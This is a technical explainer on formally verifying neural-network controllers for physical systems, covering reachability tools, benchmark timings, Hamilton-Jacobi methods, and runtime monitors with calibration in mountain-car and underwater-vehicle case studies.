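*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tool HyLAA has verified sparse linear models with thousands of dimensions. A large number of dimensions therefore doesn't by itself make verification impossible.

Linear systems avoid most of these difficulties because the effects of their starting values add up. A tool can write the starting set as a centre plus multiples of several direction vectors. A linear step transforms the centre and each direction separately, and the results define the new set exactly. For 1,000 uncertain states, the tool tracks 1,001 vectors. It needs no grid of 20¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, no higher-degree polynomials and no error interval apart from rounding. Sparse systems need even less computation because each state directly affects only a few others. If each of 1,000 equations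 has five coefficients, the model has 5,000 numbers instead of a million.

This method does not work for equations with nonlinear terms. If an equation contains (*a* + *b*)², the result includes 2*ab*, so a tool cannot calculate the effects of *a* and *b* separately and add them. The amount of computation then depends on coupling, meaning how many states affect one another. Eight variables in two separate groups of four need polynomials with at most 70 terms at degree 4. If the groups interact, the number rises to 495. Du and colleagues also mention nonlinear models with hundreds of dimensions that existing tools could verify. Yet they put the computing time for nonlinear hybrid models with only 6 to 12 dimensions at several minutes, so the larger cases do not show how long a typical model will take.

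A neural controller adds both nonlinearity and coupling. Even a linear physical system has a nonlinear closed loop when a network controls it. Each neuron in the first layer usually takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so every action depends on every measured state. The actions then affect the motion, coupling states that were separate in the physical equations.

In one of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's benchmarks, a spacecraft docks with another. The spacecraft has four states and linear equations of motion, and its network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Four of the six tools could handle this kind of network, but none of them completed the proof. The network may not be the only reason, because the starting positions cover a wide square, from 70 to 106 along each axis.

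### What branch and bound can verify

The spacecraft problem comes from the 2025 competition for such tools. The competition models motion as continuous, but Akinwande and colleagues reran its problems in fixed time steps and included their own tool, CLIPPER. Their results are therefore not official, and the proofs do not cover what happens between steps.

CLIPPER uses branch and bound, a method that has worked well for networks on their own. The tool encloses the network and the equations of motion between linear bounds and carries these bounds through the whole loop. If the bounds do not prove the property, the tool looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. A split can divide the range of a state at any time step, or the range of a neuron's input. CLIPPER chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bounds most, and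 it processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

The table gives computing times in seconds for nine of the 12 problems. A dash means the tool crashed or its sets were too loose.

| Problem | States | Steps | Neurons in hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
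| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Airplane (sets only) | 12 | 20 | 100, 100 and 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | – | – | – |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | – | – | – |
| Robot with a standard network | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Robot with a robust network | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |

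Four of the 12 properties, including the airplane's, are false, so for those the tools could only compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER did so for all four and proved six of the other eight properties. CORA solved eight problems in total and immrax seven. Two older tools, which translate the whole loop into equations with whole-number variables, could handle only four problems, and the faster one took 3,941 seconds on the simplified car.

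The quadrotor and the rotating body have networks of the same size, but the quadrotor has 12 states rather than six, and every tool that supported it failed. Its horizon is also longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. The airplane also has 12 states, and two tools enclosed its motion over 20 steps. CORA failed on both the airplane and the rotating body. The researchers attribute this to its method, which needs more computation as the number of states and the size of the network grow. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and the robots, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes and these systems turn.

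The two robots have the same equations, and their networks have the same number of neurons. The only difference is that engineers trained one network to resist small disturbances of its inputs. CORA verified the loop with that network about 36 times as fast as the loop with the other, and CLIPPER about eight times as fast. An engineer can therefore sometimes speed up a proof by changing the controller without changing the model.

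On all 12 problems, CLIPPER split only the ranges of states, not neurons, because most of the error that mattered came from the equations of motion. Unknown masses, engine strengths or currents enter a model through these equations. The networks in the competition are small, however, and larger ones might contribute more of the error.

### Working backward from the goal

Errors have more steps to accumulate over a long horizon. Akinwande and colleagues' FABRIC strategy shortens the forward calculation by working from both ends. For a 50-step horizon, it might compute 47 steps forward from the starting set and three backward from the goal.

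The backward calculation needs a different approximation for each kind of property. To prove that a system reaches its goal, the tool computes an inner set, which contains only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. The proof is complete if the whole forward set lies inside this inner set. To prove that a system avoids danger, the tool computes an outer set, which contains every state from which the system might reach an unsafe state. The forward sets must not contain any unsafe states, and the last one must also not overlap the outer set.

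For the simplified car with four states, forward analysis alone took between 1,158 and 2,928 seconds, depending on network size. FABRIC proved either property up to seven times as fast, but it needs a separate run for each property, while forward analysis proves both in one run. With both runs counted, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast. For a simple cart with four states, FABRIC was slower. For the rotating body with six states, it proved avoidance up to 1.75 times as fast but took longer to prove that the body reaches its goal, partly because inner sets are slow to compute in six dimensions.

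In the same tests, doubling the number of neurons made forward analysis take 2.5 times as long for the car but only 1.2 times as long for the rotating body. With networks of the standard size, the car took about 23 seconds per step and the rotating body about 580 seconds. The two problems differ in more than their number of states, but network size clearly explains little of that gap.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

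Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value *V*(*x*, *t*) for each state *x* and time *t* instead of storing the reachable set as a box or polynomial, so it avoids the wrapping effect. The value is the smallest safety margin the system will have in the remaining time under worst-case errors. States with a positive value are safe.

At the end of the horizon, *V* is simply the present margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The solver then works backward in time. At each point of a grid, it finds the disturbance *d* and the sensor error *e* that lower the value fastest:

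*H* = min over *d* and *e* of ∇*V* · *h*(*x*, *d*, *e*)

Here ∇*V* is the gradient of the value with respect to the state, and *h* describes how the closed loop moves, including the controller's response to the faulty measurement. The value cannot exceed the current margin. When the controller is a network, the minimum is hard to find, so Lin and colleagues bound the network's possible actions at each grid point, then take the worst action within those bounds.

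One test of the method used an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The model has three states, and the grid had 101³ points, or about a million. A graphics processor computed 20 seconds of motion on this grid in at most two seconds. The aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line as long as its camera errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set.

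The error may change at any moment within its bounds, so the calculation treats a steady camera bias like rapidly changing noise. This keeps the number of states at three. The bounds have to be wide enough to cover rare errors, but widening them does not make the calculation looser, because the controller is a simple formula and the solver can find the worst error exactly. Once the bounds cover more than 99.68% of errors, the worst error can actually drive the modelled aircraft off the runway.

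For a rover with a neural controller, the researchers used a grid with 100 points for each of the three state variables and 100 points in time. Bounding the network's actions took about 30 minutes, and solving for the values took about 20 seconds. For a version of the rover with a conventional planner, they also simulated 10,000 random runs from every grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the grid method found.

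A fourth state with 100 grid points would multiply this work by 100. With six states, the grid would hold a trillion values at each moment, which would fill about four terabytes at four bytes per value. Hamilton-Jacobi methods therefore give tight results for small systems, but an engineer can add very few unknown constants as extra states.

### Statistical bounds and fast checks

Researchers can study larger systems if they accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) analyzed a 12-state quadcopter and a 27-state engine and transmission system. They trained a neural network on simulated runs to predict a whole run from its starting state, and computed the network's reachable set in place of the system's. They then compared the network's predictions with further runs and enlarged the set until it would contain a new run with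 a chosen probability, such as 95%.

A network that predicts 27 states over 100 steps has 2,700 outputs, and the verifier has to use coarse bounds for large networks. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train a separate small network for each segment of the run. The enlarged reachable set is easier to obtain than a proof, but if it contains a run with 95% probability, up to one run in 20 may leave it.

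A check that has to finish while a vehicle is moving can use only a very small model. Du and colleagues wanted to predict three to five seconds of an electric car's motion among pedestrians within 10 to 100 milliseconds. They used a vehicle model with few dimensions but enough detail to check the distance to a pedestrian, and they limited the number of simulated runs used to compute each reachable set. They also learned in advance, from sampled runs, how far neighbouring runs can drift apart. With these simplifications, the check took about a tenth of a second.

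## A mountain car with noisy sensors

The mountain car is the smallest of the models that researchers have extended in this way. Ivanov and colleagues verified its network for exact sensors, and Ruchkin and colleagues kept the network but added sensor errors to the model. The car's position *p* and velocity *v* follow the same equations as before, except that the steepness of the hill, previously fixed at 0.0025, is now a parameter *z*:

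next velocity = *v* + 0.0015*u* − *z* cos(3*p*)

The car still starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4.

The safety property also changed. The earlier proofs concerned the car's reward, whereas Ruchkin and colleagues call a run safe if the car has reached the top, at position 0.45, after 110 steps. Ivanov and colleagues had also bounded the number of steps, at 100 for most starting positions but 112 for those between −0.59 and −0.58. Because 112 exceeds 110, the new property needed a new proof for those positions even with exact sensors.

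### Two parameters for the sensor errors

The extended model has two new parameters, *c* and *d*, which keep the same values for a whole run:

- reported position = *p* + *cv*
- reported velocity = *v* + *dp*

Here *c* lies between −1 and 1, and *d* between −0.01 and 0.02. The first equation makes the car harder to locate when it drives fast. The second makes the velocity reading depend on where the car is on the hillside.

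Suppose the car is at *p* = −0.5 and moves right at *v* = 0.05. The position error *cv* is between −0.05 and 0.05, so the sensors report a position between −0.55 and −0.45. The velocity error *dp* is 0.005 if *d* = −0.01 and −0.01 if *d* = 0.02, so they report a velocity between 0.04 and 0.055. The errors differ in other states:

| True position | True velocity | Reported position | Reported velocity |
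|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.01 to 0.005 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.55 to −0.45 | 0.04 to 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

A stationary car can therefore appear to be moving. The parameter *c* also works like a timing error. The car's next position is *p* + *v*, so a sensor with *c* = 1 reports where the car will be one step later, and one with *c* = −1 reports roughly where it was one step earlier.

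The position error is largest when the car is fast, which is also when the proof can tolerate the least error. In the version with exact sensors, Ivanov and colleagues found that the computed sets stayed small while the car climbed the left slope and grew once it raced back down. If the tool treats *c* and *d* as extra states that never change, the model has four states instead of two, and a polynomial of degree 4 can have 70 terms instead of 15.

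### Searching for a sufficient assumption box by box

With exact sensors, runs differed only in their starting position. Now they also differ in *c* and *d*, so the possible runs form a three-dimensional space. Ruchkin and colleagues search such a space in four steps:

1. Cut the space into boxes, each with a small range of starting positions, of *c* and of *d*.
2. Simulate some runs from each box, and discard the box if one of them fails. This step is optional.
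3. Run the verifier on the remaining boxes, in parallel.
4. Combine all the boxes for which the proof succeeds. Their union is the sufficient assumption.

The simulations save time because a single failed run rules out a proof for the whole box. Successful simulations don't prove that every run from a box will succeed, so the verifier still has to check those boxes. A discarded box may contain many safe runs, and an engineer can recover some of them by splitting the box into smaller ones.

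If an engineer keeps the 13 intervals of starting positions from the earlier work and divides the range of *c* into four parts and the range of *d* into three, the result is 156 boxes. The 12 successful proofs for exact sensors averaged about 15 minutes each. At that rate, one processor would need about 39 hours for all the boxes, and 20 processors would need about two hours. The real time would probably be longer, because each proof must also enclose the effects of *c* and *d*.

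The verified boxes need not form one large box. For example, the tool might verify a starting position of −0.57 when *c* is close to 0 but not when it is close to 1. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore state their first assumption as a joint condition on the starting position, *c* and *d*. Separate ranges for the three would exclude some verified combinations or include some unverified ones.

### The steeper hill and random disturbances

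The second assumption is that the car's motion follows the equations for the less steep hill, with *c* and *d* in their ranges, to within a certain error. Ruchkin and colleagues then tested the car under conditions that violate this assumption. They chose the steepness at random between 0.0025 and 0.0035, so about half of the runs were on a steeper hill, and they added small random disturbances to the motion at every step.

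In the published paper, Ruchkin and colleagues give the assumed steepness as 0.025. This is apparently a misprint for 0.0025, since they describe the assumed hill as the less steep of the two. With a steepness of 0.025, the slope's strongest pull would be almost 17 times the engine's.

The steepness stays the same during a run, so the tool could include the steeper hill by verifying each box once for each hill, which would roughly double the work. It could instead treat *z* as a fifth state ranging from 0.0025 to 0.0035, which would also cover the hills in between but raise the number of possible terms from 70 to 126. Either way, the proof would cover more runs only if the network, which Ivanov and colleagues trained on the gentler hill, could also climb the steeper one in time.

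Ruchkin and colleagues list both steepnesses among the dynamics models and exclude the steeper one by assumption. A safe run on the steeper hill therefore counts towards *e*₂, the bound for assumptions, rather than *e*₁, the bound for models. The random disturbances are a mismatch between the model and the system the researchers ran.

These disturbances would be harder to include. They are normally distributed, and the paper gives the values 0.001 and 0.0001, presumably the standard deviations for position and velocity. (If they were variances, a typical velocity disturbance would be more than six times the engine's strongest push.) A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the engineer would have to choose one. If it were three standard deviations, only about 55% of runs would stay within it for all 110 steps.

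Even then, the reachable sets would have to cover the worst case, in which every disturbance points the same way. If one ignores the slope and the controller, velocity disturbances of up to 0.0003 per step could add up to 0.033 over 110 steps, nearly half of the car's maximum speed of 0.07. Random disturbances mostly cancel, so their typical sum is about 0.001.

### Extending the model one parameter at a time

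Ruchkin and colleagues describe their general strategy in one sentence. They started with simple models of few dimensions that they could verify, and repeatedly extended them while keeping them verifiable. They do not document the intermediate models, so it is unclear whether they added *c* or *d* first, or which other parameters they tried and dropped. As a procedure, the strategy might look like this:

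1. Verify the simplest useful model.
2. Run the real system, and collect safe runs that the model cannot produce.
3. Add one parameter, or widen one range, so that the model can produce more of these runs.
4. Search for a sufficient assumption again.
5. Keep the change if the verified region is still sizeable. Otherwise, narrow the new range, use smaller boxes, or leave the behaviour to a monitor.

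If the engineer changes one thing at a time, they can tell which change made a proof fail. The kind of change also affects how many earlier proofs they can reuse. If the tool has verified boxes with *c* between −0.5 and 0.5, those proofs remain valid when the engineer widens the range to −1 to 1, and only the new boxes need checking. But if the engineer adds *d* to a model that lacked it, the old proofs cover only *d* = 0, and every box needs a new proof.

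The paper does not say how large a region must be to count as sizeable. One could judge this by the share of real runs that the proof covers. With exact sensors, Ivanov and colleagues verified 95% of the range of starting positions, but their proof covers no run with noisy readings. Suppose the tool can verify 60% of the combinations of starting position, *c* and *d* on the gentler hill, and half of the real runs take place there. If disturbances are negligible, the new proof covers 30% of real runs, so it is much more useful than the earlier one even though it verifies a smaller share of its model.

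Suppose the engineer then adds the steeper hill, and the tool verifies only 10% of the combinations on it. Coverage rises from 30% to 35%, while the computation roughly doubles. It may make more sense to leave the steeper hill out and have a monitor detect it.

### Monitoring the starting conditions and sensors

One monitor uses a Monte Carlo method to estimate the probability that the starting position, *c* and *d* lie in the verified region. At the start, it draws many random combinations of the three values. As sensor readings arrive, it uses the equations of motion to work out what each combination would produce, and gives more weight to those that fit the readings. The monitor's confidence is the share of the total weight on combinations in the verified region.

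The equations make this task fairly easy. The car starts at rest, so the first position reading has no error. If the sensors report a position of −0.5 and a velocity of −0.005, the car is at −0.5 and *d* must be −0.005 / −0.5 = 0.01. Only *c* is still unknown, and it starts to affect the readings when the car moves.

Suppose the network pushes left at full power. After one step, the velocity is about −0.0017 and the true position is still −0.5. A position reading of −0.5008 suggests that *c* is about 0.5. But a random disturbance of 0.001 in the position would change this estimate by about 0.6, so the monitor needs readings from a faster car to estimate *c* accurately.

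### Monitoring the motion

The other monitor uses ModelGuard, an existing tool that checks whether a model is consistent with recent observations. It searches for parameter values with which the equations could have produced the last six readings, within the permitted error. If it finds any, the confidence is 1.

If the tool finds none, Ruchkin and colleagues say the confidence is the percentage of the parameter space that the tool has explored and found inconsistent with the readings. Read literally, confidence in the model rises as the tool rules out more of the parameter space. They may have meant the remaining percentage.

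The two hills are hard to tell apart near the valley floor. Their effects on the velocity in one step differ by 0.001 cos(3*p*). At *p* = −0.5, the difference is 0.00007, less than a typical random disturbance. At *p* = −0.9, up the left slope, it is about 0.0009. A monitor that uses only six readings may therefore detect the steeper hill while the car is on the slope, then lose the evidence when the car passes through the valley again.

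### Calibrating each monitor

The raw confidences often do not match how frequently the assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts the log-odds of a confidence *m*:

*m*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(*aL* + *b*)), where *L* = ln(*m* / (1 − *m*))

With *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, the confidence stays the same. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which helps if the monitor's confidences are too close to 0 and 1. The researchers choose *a* and *b* from recorded runs where they know whether the assumption held. Each monitor needs only its own recordings, so different teams could develop the two monitors separately.

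To find *a* and *b*, they minimize the sum of

−(1 − λ) *y* ln *m*′ − λ (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *m*′)

over all recorded moments, where *y* is 1 if the assumption held and 0 if it did not. The weight λ sets the penalty for overconfidence. Suppose an assumption holds on 80% of the occasions on which a monitor gives a certain raw confidence. If the method could choose the corrected value for these occasions freely, it would choose 0.8 with λ = 0.5, but only 0.5 with λ = 0.8. The second setting makes false alarms more likely and missed violations less likely.

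The ModelGuard monitor was hard to calibrate because its confidence values tend to be extreme. A confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so Platt scaling cannot adjust it unless it is first capped below 1.

### Multiplying the confidences

The proof needs both assumptions to hold, so Ruchkin and colleagues multiply the two corrected confidences. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. This is the correct probability that both assumptions hold if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent.

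The product is never larger than either of its factors. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, whereas the average is 0.5 even though one of the two necessary assumptions probably fails.

The product can still be too high. Across all the moments when it equals *x*, each monitor outputs at least *x*, so with perfect calibration each assumption holds with a probability of at least *x*. If the assumptions are independent at these moments, both hold with a probability of at least *x*². A product of 0.7 therefore guarantees a probability of only 0.49. The researchers therefore proposed a more cautious formula for two monitors, the square of the product, which equals this lower bound.

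They also tested a weighted average and two methods that learn from joint recordings of both monitors. Logistic regression fits a formula to the two confidences. Sequential Bayes updates a running probability as new confidences arrive.

### How well the monitors predict safety

Ruchkin and colleagues recorded 2,002 runs containing 196,449 moments. They tuned the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this 20 times. Of the runs in which the assumptions failed, 18% were still safe. This figure estimates the probability bounded in Theorem 1, and it depends on the test conditions, including the equal mix of the two hills.

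The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a confidence separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. It is the probability that a random safe case gets a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table gives the average results for predicting safety with λ = 0.5. The last column gives the largest amount by which the average confidence exceeded the share of safe outcomes in any of ten confidence bands.

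| Method | AUC | Expected calibration error | Largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 |
| ModelGuard monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 |
| Squared product | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.175 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.467 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | −0.018 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.572 |

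The Monte Carlo monitor predicts very well whether the starting conditions and sensors satisfy their assumption (AUC 0.987). It predicts safety much less well because it does not estimate the steepness of the hill, so it can report high confidence for a car that has a good starting position and good sensors but will fail on the steeper hill. ModelGuard predicts less well whether its own assumption holds (AUC 0.764), but it adds information about the car's motion that the Monte Carlo monitor lacks.

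The product has the highest AUC, although it needs no joint recordings. Squaring it does not change how moments rank by confidence, so the AUC stays the same. Logistic regression is as well calibrated as the product on average and is not overconfident in any band. But an AUC of 0.784 means that a random unsafe case gets a higher confidence than a random safe one about 22% of the time.

A heavier penalty for overconfidence (λ = 0.8) lowered the product's largest overconfidence only from 0.180 to 0.176 and raised its expected calibration error from 0.129 to 0.223. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the ModelGuard monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or higher. They suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on safety.

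### Changing the model and its proof together

When an engineer adds a sensor parameter to the mountain car's model, the tool must recompute the reachable sets. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer describe a method that changes a model and its proof together. They call such a change a verification-preserving model update.

Their models consist of differential equations for the physical system and a written rule for which actions the controller may take. The proof is a script for KeYmaera X, a program that checks logical proofs. An update takes a model and its script and returns a new model with a new script that proves it safe. One update adds a disturbance to the differential equations, tightens the control rule to allow for it, and adapts the proof. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle.

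A car travelling at speed *v* with braking strength *B* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to stop before an obstacle, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s if *B* is 5 m/s². If the brakes may be a fifth weaker, the car must allow 50 metres. Both the rule and the proof contain the stopping distance as a formula, so a program can replace the formula in both and keep the rest of the argument.

The mountain car's network has no such formula to replace. Its behaviour depends on all its weights together, and nobody knows in advance how to change them so that the car tolerates a new sensor error. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore leave the network unchanged and look for the conditions under which it is safe. Fulton and Platzer verify the rule instead of a network, and a learning algorithm can choose among the actions that the rule permits.

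Their system can also use several models at once. At each step, it permits only actions that are safe according to every model that still fits the observations. When an observation contradicts a model, the system discards that model, which may make more actions available. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original models is accurate.

The test was a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204.

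An engineer could likewise give the mountain car a model for each hill and discard the one the readings contradict. But the network always takes the action it has learned, so it cannot act more cautiously while both models remain possible. Discarding the model of the gentler hill would help only if the engineer had a proof for the steeper hill.

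## An underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline

For the mountain car, Ruchkin and colleagues wrote the equations of both the model and the system that represented the real car, so they knew how the two differed. In their second case study, a detailed physics simulator represented the real underwater vehicle. They treated the simulator's equations as unknown and verified a simpler model that imitated its behaviour.

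### The task and the controller

The case comes from a challenge problem in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. An unmanned vehicle follows a pipeline on the seabed and inspects it for cracks with a sideways-facing sonar. The sonar works 10 to 50 metres from the pipe, so the vehicle counts as safe at a given moment if it stays within that range for the next 30 seconds.

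Every two seconds, a neural network receives the vehicle's heading relative to the pipe and its range to the pipe, and returns a turn angle. Ruchkin and colleagues trained the network with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same task, uses a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

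In the test scenario, the vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heads towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and must turn sharply left before it comes within 10 metres. Lu and colleagues assume a speed of 0.4855 m/s, so a vehicle that starts 12 metres away at 25 degrees crosses the 10-metre limit after about 10 seconds if it does not turn. The network has about five decisions in that time. The vehicle can't reach the 50-metre limit in the first 30 seconds, because it covers less than 15 metres.

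### A linear model of the simulator

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) also studies this vehicle and explains where the model comes from. The simulator takes commands for heading, speed and depth. Engineers record how the simulated vehicle responds and fit linear equations to the data, a procedure called system identification.

The model that Ruchkin and colleagues verified has eight states: two position coordinates, the heading, the velocity and four variables from system identification that have no obvious counterpart in the vehicle. In *ModelGuard*, Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021) fitted a model with four unknown parameters to a similar simulated vehicle and noted that the parameters have no physical meaning. The identified equations are linear, but the whole model is nonlinear because the change in position depends on the sine and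 cosine of the heading.

The pipe lies along the x-axis, so the vehicle's true distance from it is the coordinate *p_y*. The sonar looks at right angles to the heading θ, which gives

range reading = *p_y* / cos θ

At a distance of 15 metres and a heading of 20 degrees, for example, the range reading is about 16 metres.

### One coefficient for a delayed heading

The vehicle has to estimate its heading, and the estimate lags behind during turns. Ruchkin and colleagues do not model the estimator. They add a single coefficient *d*, between −0.1 and 1.5, and multiply it by the commanded turn *u*:

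heading reading = θ + *du*

The paper does not give the sign convention for *u*. The following example assumes that *u* is positive when the turn reduces θ, because only then does a positive *d* represent a lag.

Suppose the vehicle is heading towards the pipe at 20 degrees, the network commands a 10-degree turn away from the pipe, and the vehicle completes the turn. Its true heading is now 10 degrees. Without *d*, the model's reading is also 10 degrees. With *d* = 1, the reading is 20 degrees, as if the vehicle had not turned. Over the whole range of *d*, the reading ranges from 9 to 25 degrees.

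In a steady turn, *d* is the delay of a reading, measured in two-second cycles. If the vehicle turns 10 degrees per cycle, a reading that is two seconds late is wrong by 10 degrees, and *d* = 1. For a three-second delay, *d* = 1.5. Without this coefficient, the model would exclude a run with such a delay even if the vehicle turned in time. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore say that *d* makes the model more safety-relevant.

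The coefficient imitates the delay less well when the turn ends. Consider an estimator that closes half the gap between its estimate and the true heading in each cycle:

| Cycle | Commanded turn | True heading | Estimate | Model's reading, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| 1 | 10° | 10° | 15° | 15° |
| 2 | 0° | 10° | 12.5° | 10° |
| 3 | 0° | 10° | 11.25° | 10° |

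In the second cycle, the estimator is still 2.5 degrees behind, but the model's reading is exact for every value of *d* because the commanded turn is zero. For the same reason, the coefficient can't represent a constant compass error of a few degrees on a straight course. It also can't represent an error in the range reading.

During a longer turn of 10 degrees per cycle, this estimator's error would grow from 5 to 7.5 and then 8.75 degrees. Each error corresponds to a permitted value of *d*, but the model can reproduce all three only if *d* can change during the run, which the paper doesn't specify.

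Modelling even this simple estimator would take two extra variables, one for the current estimate and one for the unknown fraction of the gap that it closes. If the tool treats the single coefficient as a ninth variable, the number of possible terms at degree 4 rises from 495 to 715, and a tenth variable would raise it to 1,001. An estimator that combines several sensors would probably need even more variables.

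### Following the vehicle with a particle filter

The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the vehicle's current distance and heading lie in the region where verification succeeded. The corresponding assumption for the mountain car was about the start of the run, but this one is about the present moment because the safety property always covers the next 30 seconds. A proof for a vehicle at 15 metres and 10 degrees can therefore apply whenever the vehicle reaches that distance and heading.

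However, it applies only if the other states also match those in the proof. A vehicle in the middle of a turn may have different values of the four identification variables from one that has just started its run. Ruchkin and colleagues state the assumption in terms of distance and heading alone, and do not explain how they handle the other variables.

The monitor for this assumption is a particle filter, which weights guesses, called particles, by how well they fit the readings, as the mountain car's Monte Carlo monitor does. But each particle here is a guess at the vehicle's present distance and heading, so the filter moves every particle according to the dynamics model and the latest command before comparing it with the readings. Particle filters generally also replace low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones from time to time. The monitor's confidence is again the share of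 the total weight on particles inside the verified region.

The heading delay makes this harder. Suppose the readings after the 10-degree turn are 20 degrees and 15.2 metres. The vehicle may be at 10 degrees and 15.0 metres from the pipe, if the delay is a full cycle, or at 20 degrees and 14.3 metres, if there is no delay. If the filter gives these two states weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the first is in the verified region, the confidence is 0.7.

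### A stuck fin outside the model

The second assumption is that the vehicle behaves as the dynamics and measurement models predict. In the simulated runs, there is a 33% chance that a fin gets stuck and limits how fast the vehicle can turn. The model describes only a healthy vehicle, so runs with a stuck fin violate the assumption.

As with the steeper hill, adding equations for the fault would extend the proof only to starting states from which the network can still succeed, and a stuck fin makes success less likely. The researchers instead rely on ModelGuard to detect the fault, here by checking the last four observations.

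A wider range for *d* brings more safe runs into the model, but it also makes a run that has left the model harder to recognize, because it can hide the fault for a while. Suppose the network commands three turns of 10 degrees, but the stuck fin allows only 4 degrees each time. If the heading starts at 20 degrees and there is no delay, the readings are 16, 12 and 8 degrees. After the first turn, a healthy vehicle would be at 10 degrees, but with *d* = 0.6 its reading would also be 16. If *d* is constant, the second reading reveals the fault, because a healthy vehicle's would be 6. If *d* can change, a value of 1.2 explains the second reading too, and only the third rules out a healthy vehicle, since it would require a *d* of 1.8.

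Carpenter and colleagues tested ModelGuard on 36 runs of a similar vehicle, half of them with a damaged fin. The tool found 21 runs consistent with the model, so at least three of the 18 runs with a damaged fin passed the check. The test allowed an error of 0.19, which is about 11 degrees for the heading. When a run fits the model, the tool usually finds a match in less than half a second, well within the two-second control cycle. Showing with high confidence that no match exists takes too long to do while the vehicle is moving. They suggest that a system could treat a run as suspicious if the tool has found no match after a short time.

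### How well the monitors predicted safety

Ruchkin and colleagues recorded 194 runs and tested the predictions once per second during the first 20 seconds of each, which gave 3,880 samples. When the assumptions failed, 6% of runs were safe, compared with 18% for the mountain car. The 6% covers both unverified starting positions and stuck fins.

The table shows how well each method predicted safety. The figures are averages over 20 random divisions of the data, as they were for the mountain car. This table also gives standard deviations, after the ± sign.

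| Method | AUC | Expected calibration error | Largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter alone | 0.796 | 0.111 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.12 |
| ModelGuard monitor alone | 0.659 | 0.239 ± 0.06 | 0.317 ± 0.10 |
| Product | 0.821 | 0.107 ± 0.03 | 0.184 ± 0.12 |
| Squared product | 0.821 | 0.239 ± 0.07 | −0.044 ± 0.08 |
| Weighted average | 0.807 | 0.188 ± 0.06 | 0.417 ± 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.079 ± 0.03 | 0.143 ± 0.08 |
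| Sequential Bayes | 0.917 | 0.140 ± 0.02 | 0.220 ± 0.09 |

The product improves only slightly on the particle filter, perhaps because ModelGuard also predicts poorly whether its own assumption holds (AUC 0.676). Sequential Bayes does much better than the product here, although it did worse for the mountain car. It may benefit from combining evidence over time, because four observations often reveal little about the fin.

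A heavier penalty for overconfidence worked better here than for the car. With λ = 0.8, the product was no longer overconfident in any confidence band, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.310.

These results come from few independent runs. The 20 samples from one run share the same fin and nearly the same position, so they carry much less information than 20 separate runs. The product's largest overconfidence is about the same as for the mountain car, but its standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.01. Even 0.12 understates the uncertainty, because all 20 divisions reuse the same 194 runs. The paper also does not say whether samples from one run could fall into both halves, which would make the test easier.

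The 6% figure is also uncertain. If the assumptions failed on 100 runs, for example, then six of those runs were safe, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 13%.

### How much of the starting region a tool can verify

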